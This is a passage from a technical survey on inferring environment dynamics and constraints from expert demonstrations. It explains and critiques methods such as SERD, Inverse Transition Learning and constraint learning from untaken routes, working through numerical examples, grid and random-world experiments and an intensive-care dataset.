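Kim and colleagues also put a margin on state-action pairs missing from the demonstrations, but they use it to learn rewards when the dynamics are known. They keep every reward under which each demonstrator comes within a stated distance of optimal. A constant reward always qualifies, because it makes all behaviour equally good. To exclude such rewards, one of their methods requires the value of a state to exceed the value of any action that no demonstrator took there by at least $\delta$. They prove that a policy which spends a fraction $q$ of its time on missing pairs must then fall short of the best policy by at least $\delta q - \epsilon_{\min}$ per step, where $\epsilon_{\min}$ is the stated distance for the best demonstrator. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is 0.01, a policy that spends half its time on missing pairs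 falls short by at least 0.04 per step.

Pooling several demonstrators makes accidental gaps rarer. If three experts each visit a state three times and choose at random between two equally good actions, the chance that all nine choices are the same is 0.4%. However, the margin of Kim and colleagues also applies in states that nobody visited, where no demonstrator could have rejected an action. In those states it favours some rewards over others without any evidence from the demonstrations. This may be acceptable if the aim is to reproduce familiar behaviour. A transition model that treated unvisited states this way would predict that unfamiliar actions work badly, and a planner would avoid them even in a new task that needs them. Benac and colleagues impose their margin only in states that appear in the data.

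### Shortcuts that the expert did not take

The same reasoning applies to whole routes. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) considers a learner that knows how a robot moves and how to score its routes, but not which places are off limits. If a demonstration is the best permitted route from its start to its goal, every route with a better score must enter a forbidden region. Suppose the expert avoids a better-scoring route that crosses cells $x$ and $y$. At least one of those cells must be forbidden. If another demonstration passes through $y$, then $y$ is permitted, so $x$ must be forbidden.

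The program generates many routes that score better than the demonstrated ones, then looks for a map in which every cell on a demonstrated route is permitted and every better-scoring route contains at least one forbidden cell. Several maps usually fit, so the program tests each cell by marking it as permitted and checking whether any map still fits. If none does, the cell must be forbidden.

Chou and colleagues show how much a learner can infer from untaken routes on a five-by-five grid, which has about 34 million possible maps. Four demonstrations leave 256 maps if the learner uses only the fact that the visited cells are permitted. If it also uses the fact that the expert passed up better routes, only three remain. These maps differ in two cells, at least one of which is forbidden. The learner cannot tell which, because no better route passes through only one of them.

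Even with unlimited demonstrations, the learner can be certain that a point is forbidden only if it is one step from permitted ground. To show that a particular point on a route is forbidden, the learner has to know that every other point on the route is permitted, including the points next to it. The interior of a large forbidden region could therefore be safe as far as the learner can tell. Some of the edge can stay uncertain too. If routes are compared by distance, for example, there may be no shorter route that touches a long straight edge at only one point.

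The marked places are guaranteed to be forbidden only if the demonstrations are optimal, the learner knows the costs and the dynamics, and the forbidden region is at least one step thick. For continuous motion on a grid, each cell must also be entirely permitted or entirely forbidden, and the program must check at least one point in every cell that a route crosses. If it skips cells, it may mark permitted places near the region as forbidden.

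The learner can conclude less if the expert may be imperfect. If a driver takes an 11 km route that could be up to 10% longer than the shortest permitted one, the learner can infer only that routes shorter than 10 km are forbidden. A 10.5 km route may be permitted but overlooked. This corresponds to the bound of 0.9 in the earlier example, where the learner assumed that the expert's choice was nearly the best but did not assume a gap below it.

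Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, point out that the part of the map that is certainly safe may be tiny or split into separate pieces, which can leave too little to plan with. They therefore keep a probability distribution over all the constraints that fit the demonstrations.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) removes the need for known dynamics. It fits a model to the expert's recorded movements, makes small random changes to the expert's actions, and uses the model to predict the results. If a changed sequence appears to earn more reward than the expert did, the method treats it as breaking a hidden constraint. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden regions averaged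 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier method scored 0.43, even though it also had recordings of behaviour that may have broken the constraints.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an apparently better alternative must break a constraint, but their proof assumes that the true dynamics are known and the expert is perfectly optimal. With a learned model, the alternative may look better only because the model is wrong. They list the model's quality away from the demonstrations as a limitation.

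The same ambiguity affects the goal-or-dead-end example. Suppose a model predicts that $b$ works 90% of the time, which makes it worth 8.1, yet the expert always takes $a$. The learner can restore the inequality by lowering the success rate to 70%, by deciding that $b$ is forbidden, or by giving $b$ a cost of 1.8. The expert's choices fit all three explanations equally well. Benac and colleagues, in their main method, treat the reward as known and assume no hidden prohibitions, so they resolve any conflict by changing the transition model. Chou and colleagues treat the dynamics and costs as known, so they infer a forbidden region from the same kind of conflict. A learner that knows neither the reward nor the dynamics has to decide how much of the conflict to attribute to each.

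## Fitting rewards and dynamics together by maximum likelihood

Herman and colleagues' method, *simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics* (SERD), searches for the combination of reward and dynamics that makes the demonstrations most probable. They don't decide in advance how much of the conflict to attribute to each.

### A likelihood with two terms

SERD adjusts three sets of parameters. The reward weights $\theta_R$ set how much the expert values each feature on a given list, such as being at the goal. The second set, $\theta_B$, describes the believed dynamics $T_B$, and the third, $\theta_T$, describes the real dynamics $T$. Every recorded step has a state $s$, an action $a$ and a next state $s'$, and the log-likelihood adds two terms for each:

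$$L = \sum_{(s,a,s')} \Big[ \log \pi(a \mid s;\, \theta_R, \theta_B) + \log T(s' \mid s,a;\, \theta_T) \Big].$$

The full formula also has a starting-state term, which doesn't depend on these parameters. The *action term* is high when the modelled expert would probably have chosen the recorded actions. The *transition term* is high when the model predicts the recorded next states well, and maximising it alone gives the unsmoothed counting estimate.

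The believed dynamics appear only in the action term and the real dynamics only in the transition term. Herman notes in his thesis that the gradient splits into separate parts if the two models share no parameters. The records contain no outcome for drug B, so the estimate of its real effect would then stay at the starting guess, however often the clinicians passed it over. For their avoidance of the drug to change that estimate, the learner has to link the two models. It can set them equal or add a penalty that grows with the difference between them.

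### From a choice to an unseen transition

Herman and colleagues model the expert with the soft policy from the previous section, at a temperature of 1. They don't need to fit the temperature, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving it. The action values use a *soft value* in place of the maximum:

$$V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_B(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

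The soft value is a little higher than the value of the best action. For two actions worth 7.2 and 4.5, it is about 7.27. The maximum has a kink where one action overtakes another, but the soft value changes smoothly, so the learner can calculate how a small change in any parameter affects the probability of a recorded choice:

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta_i} = \frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial \theta_i} - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\, \frac{\partial Q(s,a')}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

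A change to the model makes the recorded action more probable if it raises that action's value by more than the average increase across all actions, with each action weighted by how often the modelled expert takes it.

In the goal-or-dead-end example, $a$ reaches a goal worth 10 with probability 0.8, and nobody has tried $b$. Suppose the learner's initial guess for $p$, the probability that $b$ reaches the goal, is 0.5. Then $b$ is worth 4.5, and the modelled expert takes it 6.3% of the time. Raising $p$ by 0.01 adds 0.09 to the value of $b$, which lowers the log-likelihood of each recorded choice of $a$ by about 0.0057. The transition term doesn't change, because it contains no outcome of $b$. The search therefore lowers $p$, so the recorded choices change the prediction for a transition that nobody observed.

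This effect weakens as $p$ falls, and at $p = 0.2$ it is 14 times smaller because the modelled expert hardly ever takes $b$ any more. The likelihood still rises as $p$ falls to zero, which is the collapse described in the previous section, but so slowly that a search may stop well before $p$ reaches zero. The reported value of $p$ then depends partly on the starting guess and the stopping rule.

The action term also raises the estimate for $a$, since a higher success rate would make the expert's choice look more sensible. Suppose $a$ worked in eight of ten attempts and the learner holds $p$ at one half. The joint fit then puts the success rate of $a$ at about 0.85 instead of 0.80. The two recorded failures keep the estimate from rising further, but an untried action has no recorded outcomes to limit the change.

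To find out how a parameter affects action values further back, the learner uses a second equation:

$$\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial \theta_i} = \frac{\partial R(s,a)}{\partial \theta_i} + \gamma \sum_{s'} \frac{\partial T_B(s' \mid s,a)}{\partial \theta_i} V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_B(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \frac{\partial Q(s',a')}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

The first part is the effect on the immediate reward. The second is the effect on where the action leads, weighted by the value of each destination. The last part passes back effects from later states, so the expert's choices can provide evidence about states the expert never entered. Suppose $b$ leads to an unvisited state half the time, and the modelled expert would take action $c$ there half the time. With a discount of 0.9, a small change in the value of $c$ changes the value of $b$ by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5% of that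 amount. The expert's avoidance of $b$ is then weak evidence that $c$ works badly, but it is equally strong evidence against the other actions in that state.

The same choices also affect the reward weights. Suppose $b$ may have an unknown immediate cost. Raising the cost by 1 lowers the value of $b$ by 1, while lowering $p$ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.9. An ordinary gradient step changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the likelihood, so the first step lowers the value of $b$ 81 times as much through $p$ as through the cost. If the programmer had written $p$ as a percentage, the first step would lower the value about 123 times as much through the cost as through $p$. When both explanations fit the demonstrations equally well, which one the search returns can depend on choices as arbitrary as the units.

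### The search and its guarantees

The program first estimates the dynamics from transition counts and chooses initial reward weights. It computes the soft action values, converts them into a policy, and computes the derivative of each action value with respect to each parameter. It then sums the gradient over all recorded steps, moves the parameters a small step in the direction that increases the likelihood, and repeats these calculations until the parameters converge.

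Most of the computation goes into finding how the action values change with the parameters. With $N$ parameters, solving the equations directly takes on the order of $N(|S||A|)^3$ operations. The program can instead start from a guess and apply the second equation repeatedly, which takes on the order of $N(|S||A|)^2$ operations per sweep. For a grid with 400 cells, five actions and 47 parameters, the direct solution needs about 376 billion operations and a sweep needs 188 million, ignoring constants. Starting each round from the previous round's answer reduces the number of sweeps. If the 17,825 state-treatment pairs of ICU-Sepsis each had a separate parameter for every next state, a single sweep would take about four thousand trillion operations.

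Each time we apply the soft value equations to any two guesses at the action values, the largest difference between them is multiplied by at most $\gamma$, so all guesses converge to the same answer. Herman and colleagues prove the same for the sweeps that compute the gradient, and another theorem shows that the gradient exists as long as the transition model is differentiable. With a discount of 0.99, about 460 sweeps are enough to reduce any initial error to 1% of its original size.

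Both convergence results hold the parameters fixed. They show that the program can correctly evaluate any given reward and transition model and find the direction that increases the likelihood. They don't show that following that direction leads to the best model, that there is only one best model, or that the best model is true. Herman acknowledges that the likelihood can have several peaks and that the search can get stuck on a low one. He suggests starting the search from many random points and having a person choose among equally good answers. Benac and colleagues later cited the slow search and its local peaks among their reasons for using a different method, which the next section describes.

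### Two answers for two states

In Herman's thesis, SERD finds both explanations of the expert's behaviour in the two-state example from the first section. He generated 5,000 sets of demonstrations in which the expert always takes the first action, and started each search from a random reward weight. Some searches ended with the explanation that the expert wants the second state, and others with the explanation that the expert wants to stay in the first.

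For comparison, Herman ran ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with the dynamics fixed at the counting estimate, and it found only the first explanation. The estimate's smoothing rule gives the untried action a one-half chance of reaching the second state, less than the recorded action's 2/3, so only an expert who wants the second state would choose the recorded action. A starting guess above 2/3 for the untried action would have given the opposite answer, so the apparent certainty about the expert's goal came from the smoothing rule.

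The explanation that the expert wants to stay in the first state had a slightly lower likelihood than the other, and Herman suggests that this might indicate which explanation is more likely. But the difference may come from the soft policy. The recorded action reaches the second state 2/3 of the time, so an untried action can be worse at reaching it by up to 2/3. The recorded action stays in the first state only 1/3 of the time, so an untried action can be worse at staying by at most 1/3. With rewards of the same size, the soft policy therefore makes the recorded choice more probable if the expert wants the second state. This follows from how the recorded action works and isn't evidence about what the expert wants.

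### Forest and open ground

In their main 2016 experiment, a navigation task, Herman and colleagues divided a satellite image into cells of forest and open terrain. The traveller can try to move in one of four directions or stay put. On open terrain, a move succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the traveller slips to the left or right. In the forest, a move succeeds with probability 0.3, and the traveller goes backwards, left, right or nowhere with probability 0.175 each. The reward is higher at the goal and on brighter parts of the image, such as roads.

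With these numbers, the forest is much slower to cross than the success rates suggest. On open terrain the traveller advances 0.8 cells per step on average. In the forest, backward moves cancel more than half of the successful moves, so the average advance is 0.125 cells per step, or eight steps per cell. A good traveller will often take a longer route around the trees, and its recordings will then contain few forest transitions.

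The learner fits one transition model for each of the four moves in the forest, another four for open terrain, and one for staying put. Each of the nine models has five possible outcomes, which makes 45 parameters. The only other parameters are two reward weights.

Herman and colleagues compared SERD with two other methods. One uses the same soft model of the expert but fits only the reward, keeping the dynamics fixed at the counting estimate. The other, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, reweights sample routes from a known policy instead of planning with a model. It normally requires recordings of non-expert behaviour, so the researchers generated substitutes from the estimated dynamics and an imitation of the expert.

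SERD assigned a higher probability to new demonstrations from the true expert than either alternative did, and its estimates of the dynamics and the policy were closer to the truth. Its advantage in predicting demonstrations was statistically significant with more than three training demonstrations. Herman and colleagues then applied the learned rewards and dynamics to a second satellite image. SERD again did best, but the difference was significant only with more than 12 demonstrations.

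The comparison favoured SERD in one respect, because the simulated expert followed exactly the kind of soft policy that SERD assumes. But the version with fixed dynamics had the same advantage and started from the same counts, so the difference between the two is good evidence that the expert's choices improved the transition model.

### How much comes from sharing

Much of the extrapolation, however, comes from using one model for all forest cells. A separate model for each cell-action pair would require 10,000 outcome parameters on the 20-by-20 grid, instead of 45. With a shared model, a single recorded step north in one forest cell informs the prediction for going north in every forest cell, including those the expert never entered. This sharing happens in the transition term, so plain counting benefits in the same way.

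The test on the second map also depends on sharing, because a model of going north in a forest applies to any forest, whereas a model of one particular cell would be useless on another image. The experiment shows that the expert's choices improve a model that already generalises in this way. It doesn't show how much they would help in a hospital, where nobody can say in advance which patient conditions respond identically to a drug.

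Sharing also spreads errors if the grouping is wrong. In the experiment the grouping was correct because the simulator used the same probabilities in every forest cell. If half the forest were swamp, the shared model would make confident predictions about the swamp from recordings of the dry half, and it could not represent the difference between them.

The starting guess also happened to be nearly right in the forest, the terrain the expert had most reason to avoid. With no data, counting gives each of the five outcomes a probability of 0.2, close to the true values of 0.3 for one outcome and 0.175 for each of the others. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, is only 0.03 between the uniform guess and the truth in the forest, compared with 0.97 on open terrain.

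A second version of SERD in Herman's thesis shows how the estimated dynamics can go wrong in rarely visited places. This version assumes that the expert plans perfectly but makes random errors when acting. With no preference for some transition models over others, it predicted demonstrations on the first map better than the alternatives, but it estimated the dynamics less accurately and did poorly on the second map. Herman found that it had adjusted its estimates of the rarely observed forest transitions to make the policy fit better. Adding a preference for spread-out outcomes solved both problems. That preference suits this forest, where outcomes are spread out, but it would be misleading on ice that always carries the traveller the same way.

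### When belief and reality are set equal

The forest experiment uses the same 45 parameters for the dynamics the expert believes in and the real dynamics, which is why the expert's choices could improve the estimate of the real dynamics. Herman warns that sharing the parameters biases the result if the expert is mistaken about the dynamics, and leaves separate models to future work.

In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fitted the reward and the believed dynamics together, with an adjustable weight on how well the believed dynamics predict the recorded next states. They gave the learner 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each in a five-by-five grid that allows no diagonal moves. With a weight of 0.001, the fitted dynamics included many diagonal moves, most of them towards the goal. These moves make the recorded choices more probable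 because they make the expert's actions look better than they are. With a weight of 0.5 or 10, the learner predicted fewer impossible moves and placed the high rewards closer to the true goal.

Wei and colleagues explain that without such a constraint, the learner cannot tell whether the reward is truly high or the dynamics are falsely optimistic. They compare the lowest-weight version to SERD, but the comparison applies only if SERD keeps the believed dynamics separate. In the forest experiment, the recorded outcomes counted in full towards the shared model. A later section covers experts whose beliefs are wrong.

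### People steering a robot through a crowd

Herman's thesis also tests SERD on human demonstrations. People steered a robot through a busy simulated hallway where pedestrians kept to the right. The shortest route cut diagonally across the hallway, but everyone drove with the flow on the right and crossed at an intersection. The learner had up to 20 of these demonstrations and used four shared transition models: moving with the flow, moving against it, moving across it, and standing still. A penalty kept the fitted dynamics close to the initial counting estimate.

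SERD predicted the drivers' actions better than the alternatives, both from the original starting area and from a new one. Because the true probabilities were unknown, Herman had built a reference model from a larger set of recordings. SERD's dynamics were also closer to this model than the counting estimate was.

Within the range that Herman tried, a stronger penalty always made the dynamics more accurate, but with larger training sets it didn't improve the predictions of the drivers' actions. He suggests that people may not behave exactly as the soft policy assumes. If so, some changes to the dynamics helped the model imitate the drivers only by compensating for errors in the model of their choices, and these changes made the dynamics less accurate. Herman chose the penalty that gave the best predictions of the drivers' actions, even though this could make the dynamics less accurate.

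The better dynamics were most useful for predicting when the robot would arrive. SERD's predicted arrival times were close to those in simulated runs of its own policy, while the other two methods' predictions were far off. The robot reached the goal only slightly faster with SERD.

In parts of the hallway that the demonstrations rarely or never covered, the relative entropy method sometimes drove the robot into a corner and left it there. The method that fitted only the reward had fewer such traps, although both used the same counting estimate of the dynamics. So at least some of the relative entropy method's failures in unfamiliar places must have come from the reward or the way it was fitted.

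## Fitting dynamics with hard constraints on the expert's choices

SERD balances fit to the expert's choices against fit to the recorded outcomes, so some of those choices can still look like mistakes in its final model. *Inverse Transition Learning* (ITL; Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by searching only among transition models in which the expert's choices are good, for the one closest to the recorded outcomes. The learner must already know the reward.

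### Two constraints in every visited state

ITL is built around the set of near-optimal actions in each state, which contains every action whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best:

$$E(s) = \Big\{ a : \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a) \le \epsilon \Big\}.$$

The learner cannot calculate this set, which depends on the real dynamics, so it assumes that the set consists of the actions recorded in that state. Under the fitted model, every recorded action must be worth at least $\epsilon$ more than every unrecorded one, which is the choice inequality again, and any two recorded actions must have values within $\epsilon$ of each other.

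These constraints can rule out the true dynamics. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1 and three actions are worth 10, 9.5 and 8.9. The expert takes the first two. The third is 1.1 below the best action, so it is outside the set, but it is only 0.6 below the second, and the first constraint requires a gap of at least 1. The true dynamics violate this constraint, so ITL cannot recover them with any amount of data. The method suits problems where a clear gap in value separates the actions experts take from those they avoid.

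Benac and colleagues prove that if the expert always takes the single best action, any model meeting the constraints in every state has the same best policy as the real environment. When an agent follows the expert's policy in the fitted model, the expert's action in each state is worth at least $\epsilon$ more than any alternative, so changing the action in one state never helps. A policy that no such change can improve is optimal. The theorem covers only the policy, so the fitted model can still be wrong about where most actions lead.

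### Finding the closest model

The constraints are hard to use directly because the values in them depend on the unknown dynamics. The value of following a policy $\pi$ satisfies $V = R_\pi + \gamma T_\pi V$, where $R_\pi$ and $T_\pi$ are the rewards and transitions under that policy. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V = (I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1} R_\pi.$$

The unknown probabilities therefore appear twice in each constraint, once as the chances of reaching each next state and again in the values of those states. The set of permitted models can then be non-convex, meaning a mixture of two permitted models may be forbidden, and a search through such a set can get stuck.

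ITL avoids this by calculating the values from a fixed reference model, which is the counting estimate in the first round. Each constraint then becomes linear in the unknown probabilities. Among the models that satisfy all the constraints, the program minimises

$$\sum_{s,a,s'} N(s,a,s')\,\big[T(s' \mid s,a) - \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\big]^2,$$

where $N(s,a,s')$ is the number of recorded transitions and $\hat T$ is the counting estimate. A quadratic loss with linear constraints is a *quadratic programme*, and standard software can find its minimum without getting trapped in a local one.

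The programme can change the estimates for actions the expert did take. Suppose action $a$ reached a goal worth 10 in eight of ten attempts, action $b$ reached it in one of two, and every failure led to a dead end worth 0. With a discount of 0.9 and no immediate rewards, their values are 7.2 and 4.5. The expert used both actions, so with a margin of 0.9 their success rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Ignoring smoothing, the closest permitted model has success rates of 77% and 67%. The estimate for $b$ moves five times as far as the estimate for $a$ because $b$ has a fifth as many observations.

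If nobody tried an action, all its transition counts are zero, so its loss is zero whatever the model predicts. Suppose now that $a$ works only four times in ten, which makes it worth 3.6, and that the untried $b$ can lead to the goal, to a halfway state worth 5 or to the dead end. With a margin of 0.9, the expected value of the state after $b$ can be at most 3. Action $b$ might always reach the dead end, or reach the goal 30% of the time and the dead end 70%, or reach the halfway state 60% of the time and the dead end 40%. All three meet the constraint and have zero loss, so the answer depends on the software that solves the problem. Benac and colleagues call the problem strictly convex, which would guarantee a single solution, but it isn't strictly convex with these zero counts.

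Adding the smoothing constant to the weights would fix this. The solution would then be the permitted estimate closest to the uniform guess. Here, that estimate gives the goal 13%, the halfway state 33% and the dead end 53%. Benac and colleagues report a near-uniform prediction for the intravenous treatment that clinicians never gave. This looks like the result of such a rule, but it could also come from a solver that tends to return spread-out solutions.

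### Repeating the fit

The first solution meets the constraints only for the values calculated from the counting estimate. The new model implies different values, so ITL plans in the new model and checks whether the near-optimal actions in each visited state match the recorded ones. If they differ in any state, it recalculates the values and solves the programme again.

To recalculate the values, the program needs a policy for every state. In states the expert visited, it uses the expert's policy in every round, with equal probability for each recorded action. In unvisited states, it gives every action equal probability in the first round, then uses whichever action is best in the current model.

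This switch can break a constraint that was satisfied. Suppose $a$ is worth 7.2, the margin is 0.9, and the current model predicts that the untried $b$ always leads to an unvisited state. Suppose also that this state is worth 6 under the equal mixture of actions and 8 under the best action there. The switch then raises the value of $b$ from 5.4, which is within the limit of 6.3, to 7.2, which exceeds it. The next round must make $b$ less likely to reach that state, lower the state's estimated value, or raise the estimate for $a$. An error about a state the expert never visited can therefore change the prediction for an action in a familiar state.

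ITL keeps the constraints from all earlier rounds when it adds new ones, although the earlier ones are based on values it has since revised. In principle, the accumulated constraints could conflict, so that no model satisfies them all. In the reported experiments, the final models satisfy all the constraints they were checked against.

When the loop ends, planning with the original reward is guaranteed to choose a recorded action in every visited state. The guarantee doesn't cover unvisited states or other rewards, and it doesn't limit how far the predicted next states can be from the real ones.

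### Sampling many models instead of choosing one

The Bayesian version, which Benac and colleagues published alongside ITL in 2026, keeps a large collection of permitted models instead of a single estimate. It starts with a *Dirichlet distribution* for each state-action pair, which assigns a probability density to every possible set of next-state probabilities. The more transitions the data contain for a pair, the narrower its distribution. The constraints then rule out every model in which the expert's choices would be bad.

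To sample from what remains, an early version of the method drew models from the Dirichlet distributions and discarded those that broke a constraint, but with many constraints almost every draw is discarded. The 2026 version adapts an algorithm from *Nested Sampling with Constrained Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Betancourt, 2010). Ordinary Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the current model as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and simulates its movement over a landscape where more probable models are lower. After a fixed number of steps, the particle's position becomes the next candidate sample.

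Betancourt treats a constraint as a wall. If a step carries the particle through the wall, the program leaves it there but reverses the part of its momentum that points at the wall:

$$p' = p - 2(p \cdot \hat n)\,\hat n,$$

where $p$ is the momentum and $\hat n$ is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary. The next step usually brings the particle back inside. Moving it back to the wall straight away would seem more natural, but the simulated motion would then no longer work the same way forwards and backwards, and the sampler relies on this symmetry to visit models with the right frequency. If the last step ends outside the wall, the program rejects the candidate.

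The sampler also has to start from dynamics that satisfy the constraints, so the Bayesian version starts from the ITL estimate. Benac and colleagues report that this version rejects between 20% and 60% of candidates, compared with nearly 100% for simple rejection sampling.

A low rejection rate doesn't show that the samples cover all the permitted models. Kroupa, Csányi and Handley (2025), in *Resonances in reflective Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, studied samplers that bounce in this inexact way, after stepping through the boundary rather than at it. They started many particles from one point inside a 100-dimensional sphere, where the samples should end up evenly spread. With small steps, the particles spread out and then gathered again near the opposite side. The Bayesian version of ITL also starts from one point, and a transition model for a 25-state grid with four actions has 2,400 dimensions.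 The sampler's target distribution isn't uniform in ITL, so the result may not carry over exactly. But if the sampler mixes slowly, its samples will be too similar and the learner will look too certain. Runs from several starting models would help to reveal slow mixing.

### Tests in simulated worlds

Benac and colleagues tested both versions on a five-by-five grid and ten random worlds. On the grid, a traveller starts in one corner and earns 10 points for reaching the opposite one. The traveller loses 5 points for moving across a barrier and 0.1 for any other move. A move goes as planned 80% of the time, and otherwise the traveller ends up next to the intended cell. In the transfer task, the barrier is in a different place.

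Each random world has 15 states and five actions, and each action in each state can lead to five randomly chosen states. State 1 has the highest reward and state 15 the lowest. The transfer task reverses this order.

In the main comparison, the expert has more than one near-optimal action in about 40% of the states. The baselines are counting, SERD with the reward given, and samples from the Dirichlet distributions without the constraints. For the two sampling methods, Benac and colleagues plan in each of 5,000 sampled models and average the resulting policies, which selects the most common action in each state. Each score below is the share of all states, visited or not, in which the chosen action is near-optimal. "Distance" is the total difference between the learned and real transition probabilities, so lower is better.

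| Method | Grid, original task | Grid, transfer | Grid, distance | Random, original task | Random, transfer | Random, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.37 | 0.39 | 141 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 111 |
| SERD | 0.65 | 0.50 | 138 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 111 |
| ITL | 0.65 | 0.51 | 137 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 102 |
| Samples without constraints | 0.38 | 0.39 | 160 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 127 |
| Bayesian ITL | 0.78 | 0.64 | 159 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 123 |

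On the original tasks, ITL does far better than counting. It also does clearly better than SERD in the random worlds, but the two are tied on the grid. Benac and colleagues point to ITL's better results on the worst 1% of grid data sets, where its policy earns 104 points on average and SERD's earns 56. The published version used 100 data sets for the grid, so this difference rests on very few of them. Over the worst 5%, the averages are 110 and 109. ITL is also much faster, taking about a third of a second on the grid, while SERD takes about two minutes.

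The simulated expert treats all near-optimal actions alike and never takes any others, which suits ITL. The forest experiment was biased towards SERD instead.

The way the data were generated may have helped too. The main text describes ordinary recordings, with five runs of 15 steps on the grid and three runs of ten steps in each random world. An appendix instead describes picking a share of the states, finding every near-optimal action in each, and sampling each action ten times on the grid or five times in a random world. With such data, no near-optimal action is missing from a sampled state by chance, so ITL never wrongly treats one as rejected. If the experiments followed the appendix, they don't show how much the gaps in ordinary recordings would harm ITL's results.

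Much of the improvement on the original task could also come from copying. In every visited state, ITL always chooses an action the expert was recorded taking, and a program that repeated the expert's actions would do equally well there. If half the states were visited, they would contribute 0.50 to the score. A total of 0.65 would then mean that ITL chose well in only 30% of the other states. The comparison doesn't include such a copying program, so it doesn't show how much the transition model adds.

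In an earlier experiment, Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings*, 2023) gave the learner the expert's complete policy in a world with 15 ordinary states and six actions. They measured how much value each policy lost compared with the best one, summed over the states. With 300 recorded runs and the least careful expert they tried, the expert's policy lost 9.4 points, policies from the constrained models lost 8.8 and those from counting lost 20.1. With only 15 runs, the constrained models did no better than the expert. Most of the advantage over counting therefore came from knowing what the expert does, though with enough data the models also helped to choose among the expert's actions.

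In the same experiment, more data of the same kind improved counting but didn't fix it. With a perfectly optimal expert, increasing the number of runs from 15 to 300 raised the share of states where counting led to the best action from 67% to 83%. In the remaining states, it still led to an action the expert had rejected. The constrained models scored 100% with either amount of data because the constraints guarantee this score.

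### Better decisions from a model that is hardly more accurate

ITL raises the share of good decisions on the grid from 0.37 to 0.65, but reduces the distance to the real dynamics only from 141 to 137. The grid has 100 state-action pairs, so totals above 100 suggest that the measure sums absolute differences in probability, which can reach 2 for each pair. If so, the average error per pair fell from 1.41 to 1.37. A uniform guess has an error of about 1.6 for an ordinary move in the middle of the grid, so most of the model must still be close to guesswork.

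A small correction to the estimated probabilities can change a planner's decision. In the earlier example, $a$ is worth 3.6 and $b$ is untried. Suppose $b$ really leads to the halfway state 60% of the time and to the dead end 40%. Under the uniform guess, $b$ is worth 4.5, so the planner wrongly chooses it. The corrected estimate of 13%, 33% and 53% gives $b$ its true value of 2.7, so the planner chooses $a$, even though the total error in the probabilities has fallen only from 0.67 to 0.53.

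The constraint corrects the expected value of the next state, but not the individual probabilities. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls two models *value equivalent* if they give the same results whenever a planner uses them to update a given set of values under a given set of policies. Grimm presents this as an advantage because a model with limited capacity can use that capacity for what matters for planning. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that such models can omit aspects of the environment irrelevant to the task.

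Those aspects can matter when the reward changes. Suppose the halfway state is worth 7 in a new task and the other values stay the same. The real value of $b$ is now 3.78, so $b$ is the best action. Under the corrected model, the value of $b$ is only 3.3, so $a$ still looks best. Under the original uniform guess, it is 5.1, which is too high but leads to the right choice. A constraint learned from one task can therefore worsen decisions in another.

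This helps to explain the small gain in the random worlds, where ITL raises the transfer score only from 0.46 to 0.50. Reversing the rewards makes the expert's old choices bad, and counting is enough to detect this, because the recordings show where those actions lead. The learner then has to find the best of the remaining actions. The expert's choices show that each of these was worse than the chosen action under the old reward, but not how they compare with each other. When the expert is perfectly optimal and takes only one action in each state, the gain is even smaller, from 0.36 to 0.39.

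On the grid, the transfer score rises further, from 0.39 to 0.51 with ITL and to 0.64 with the Bayesian version. The two grid tasks have more in common because they share the same start and goal, so an action that leads away from the goal is usually bad in both.

The Bayesian version scores only 0.38 on transfer in the random worlds, lower than counting. The sampling seems to be responsible rather than the constraints, because the same procedure scores 0.31 without them. With the smoothing constant of 0.001 that Benac and colleagues use, each unconstrained sample puts almost all of an untried action's probability on one randomly chosen state. On the grid, such a guess has an average error of 1.92, compared with about 1.6 for the uniform guess. This also explains why the sampled models are further from the real dynamics than the counting estimate. Each one contains a confident guess, as SERD's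 model did for the intravenous treatment, and only the differences between samples show that the outcome is unknown.

The Bayesian version does best on the grid. Benac and colleagues attribute part of its success there to the averaged policy, which sometimes varies its action, so a traveller who would otherwise keep walking into a wall eventually tries something else. This can raise the points earned, but it can't explain the score of 0.78, which counts only the most popular action in each state.

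### Tests on intensive-care records

The clinical test uses MIMIC-IV, a public database from a hospital in Boston. Benac and colleagues selected 1,684 intensive-care stays of adults with low blood pressure, which gave about 100,000 transitions between 36 patient conditions. The four treatment options are no treatment, intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and fluids with vasopressors. The reward starts at 60 and drops by 10 for each level of severity in oxygen ratio, blood pressure and creatinine.

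Nobody knows the real dynamics of these patients, so Benac and colleagues define the right answers by what the clinicians did. A treatment counts as near-optimal in a condition if the clinicians gave it in at least 5% of the recorded visits to that condition. This rule prevents a few unusual decisions from making a treatment look good. But each condition has nearly 2,800 visits on average, so a treatment that clinicians gave 100 times can count as rejected. If the patients who received it shared something the 36 conditions don't capture, the treatment may have been right for them.

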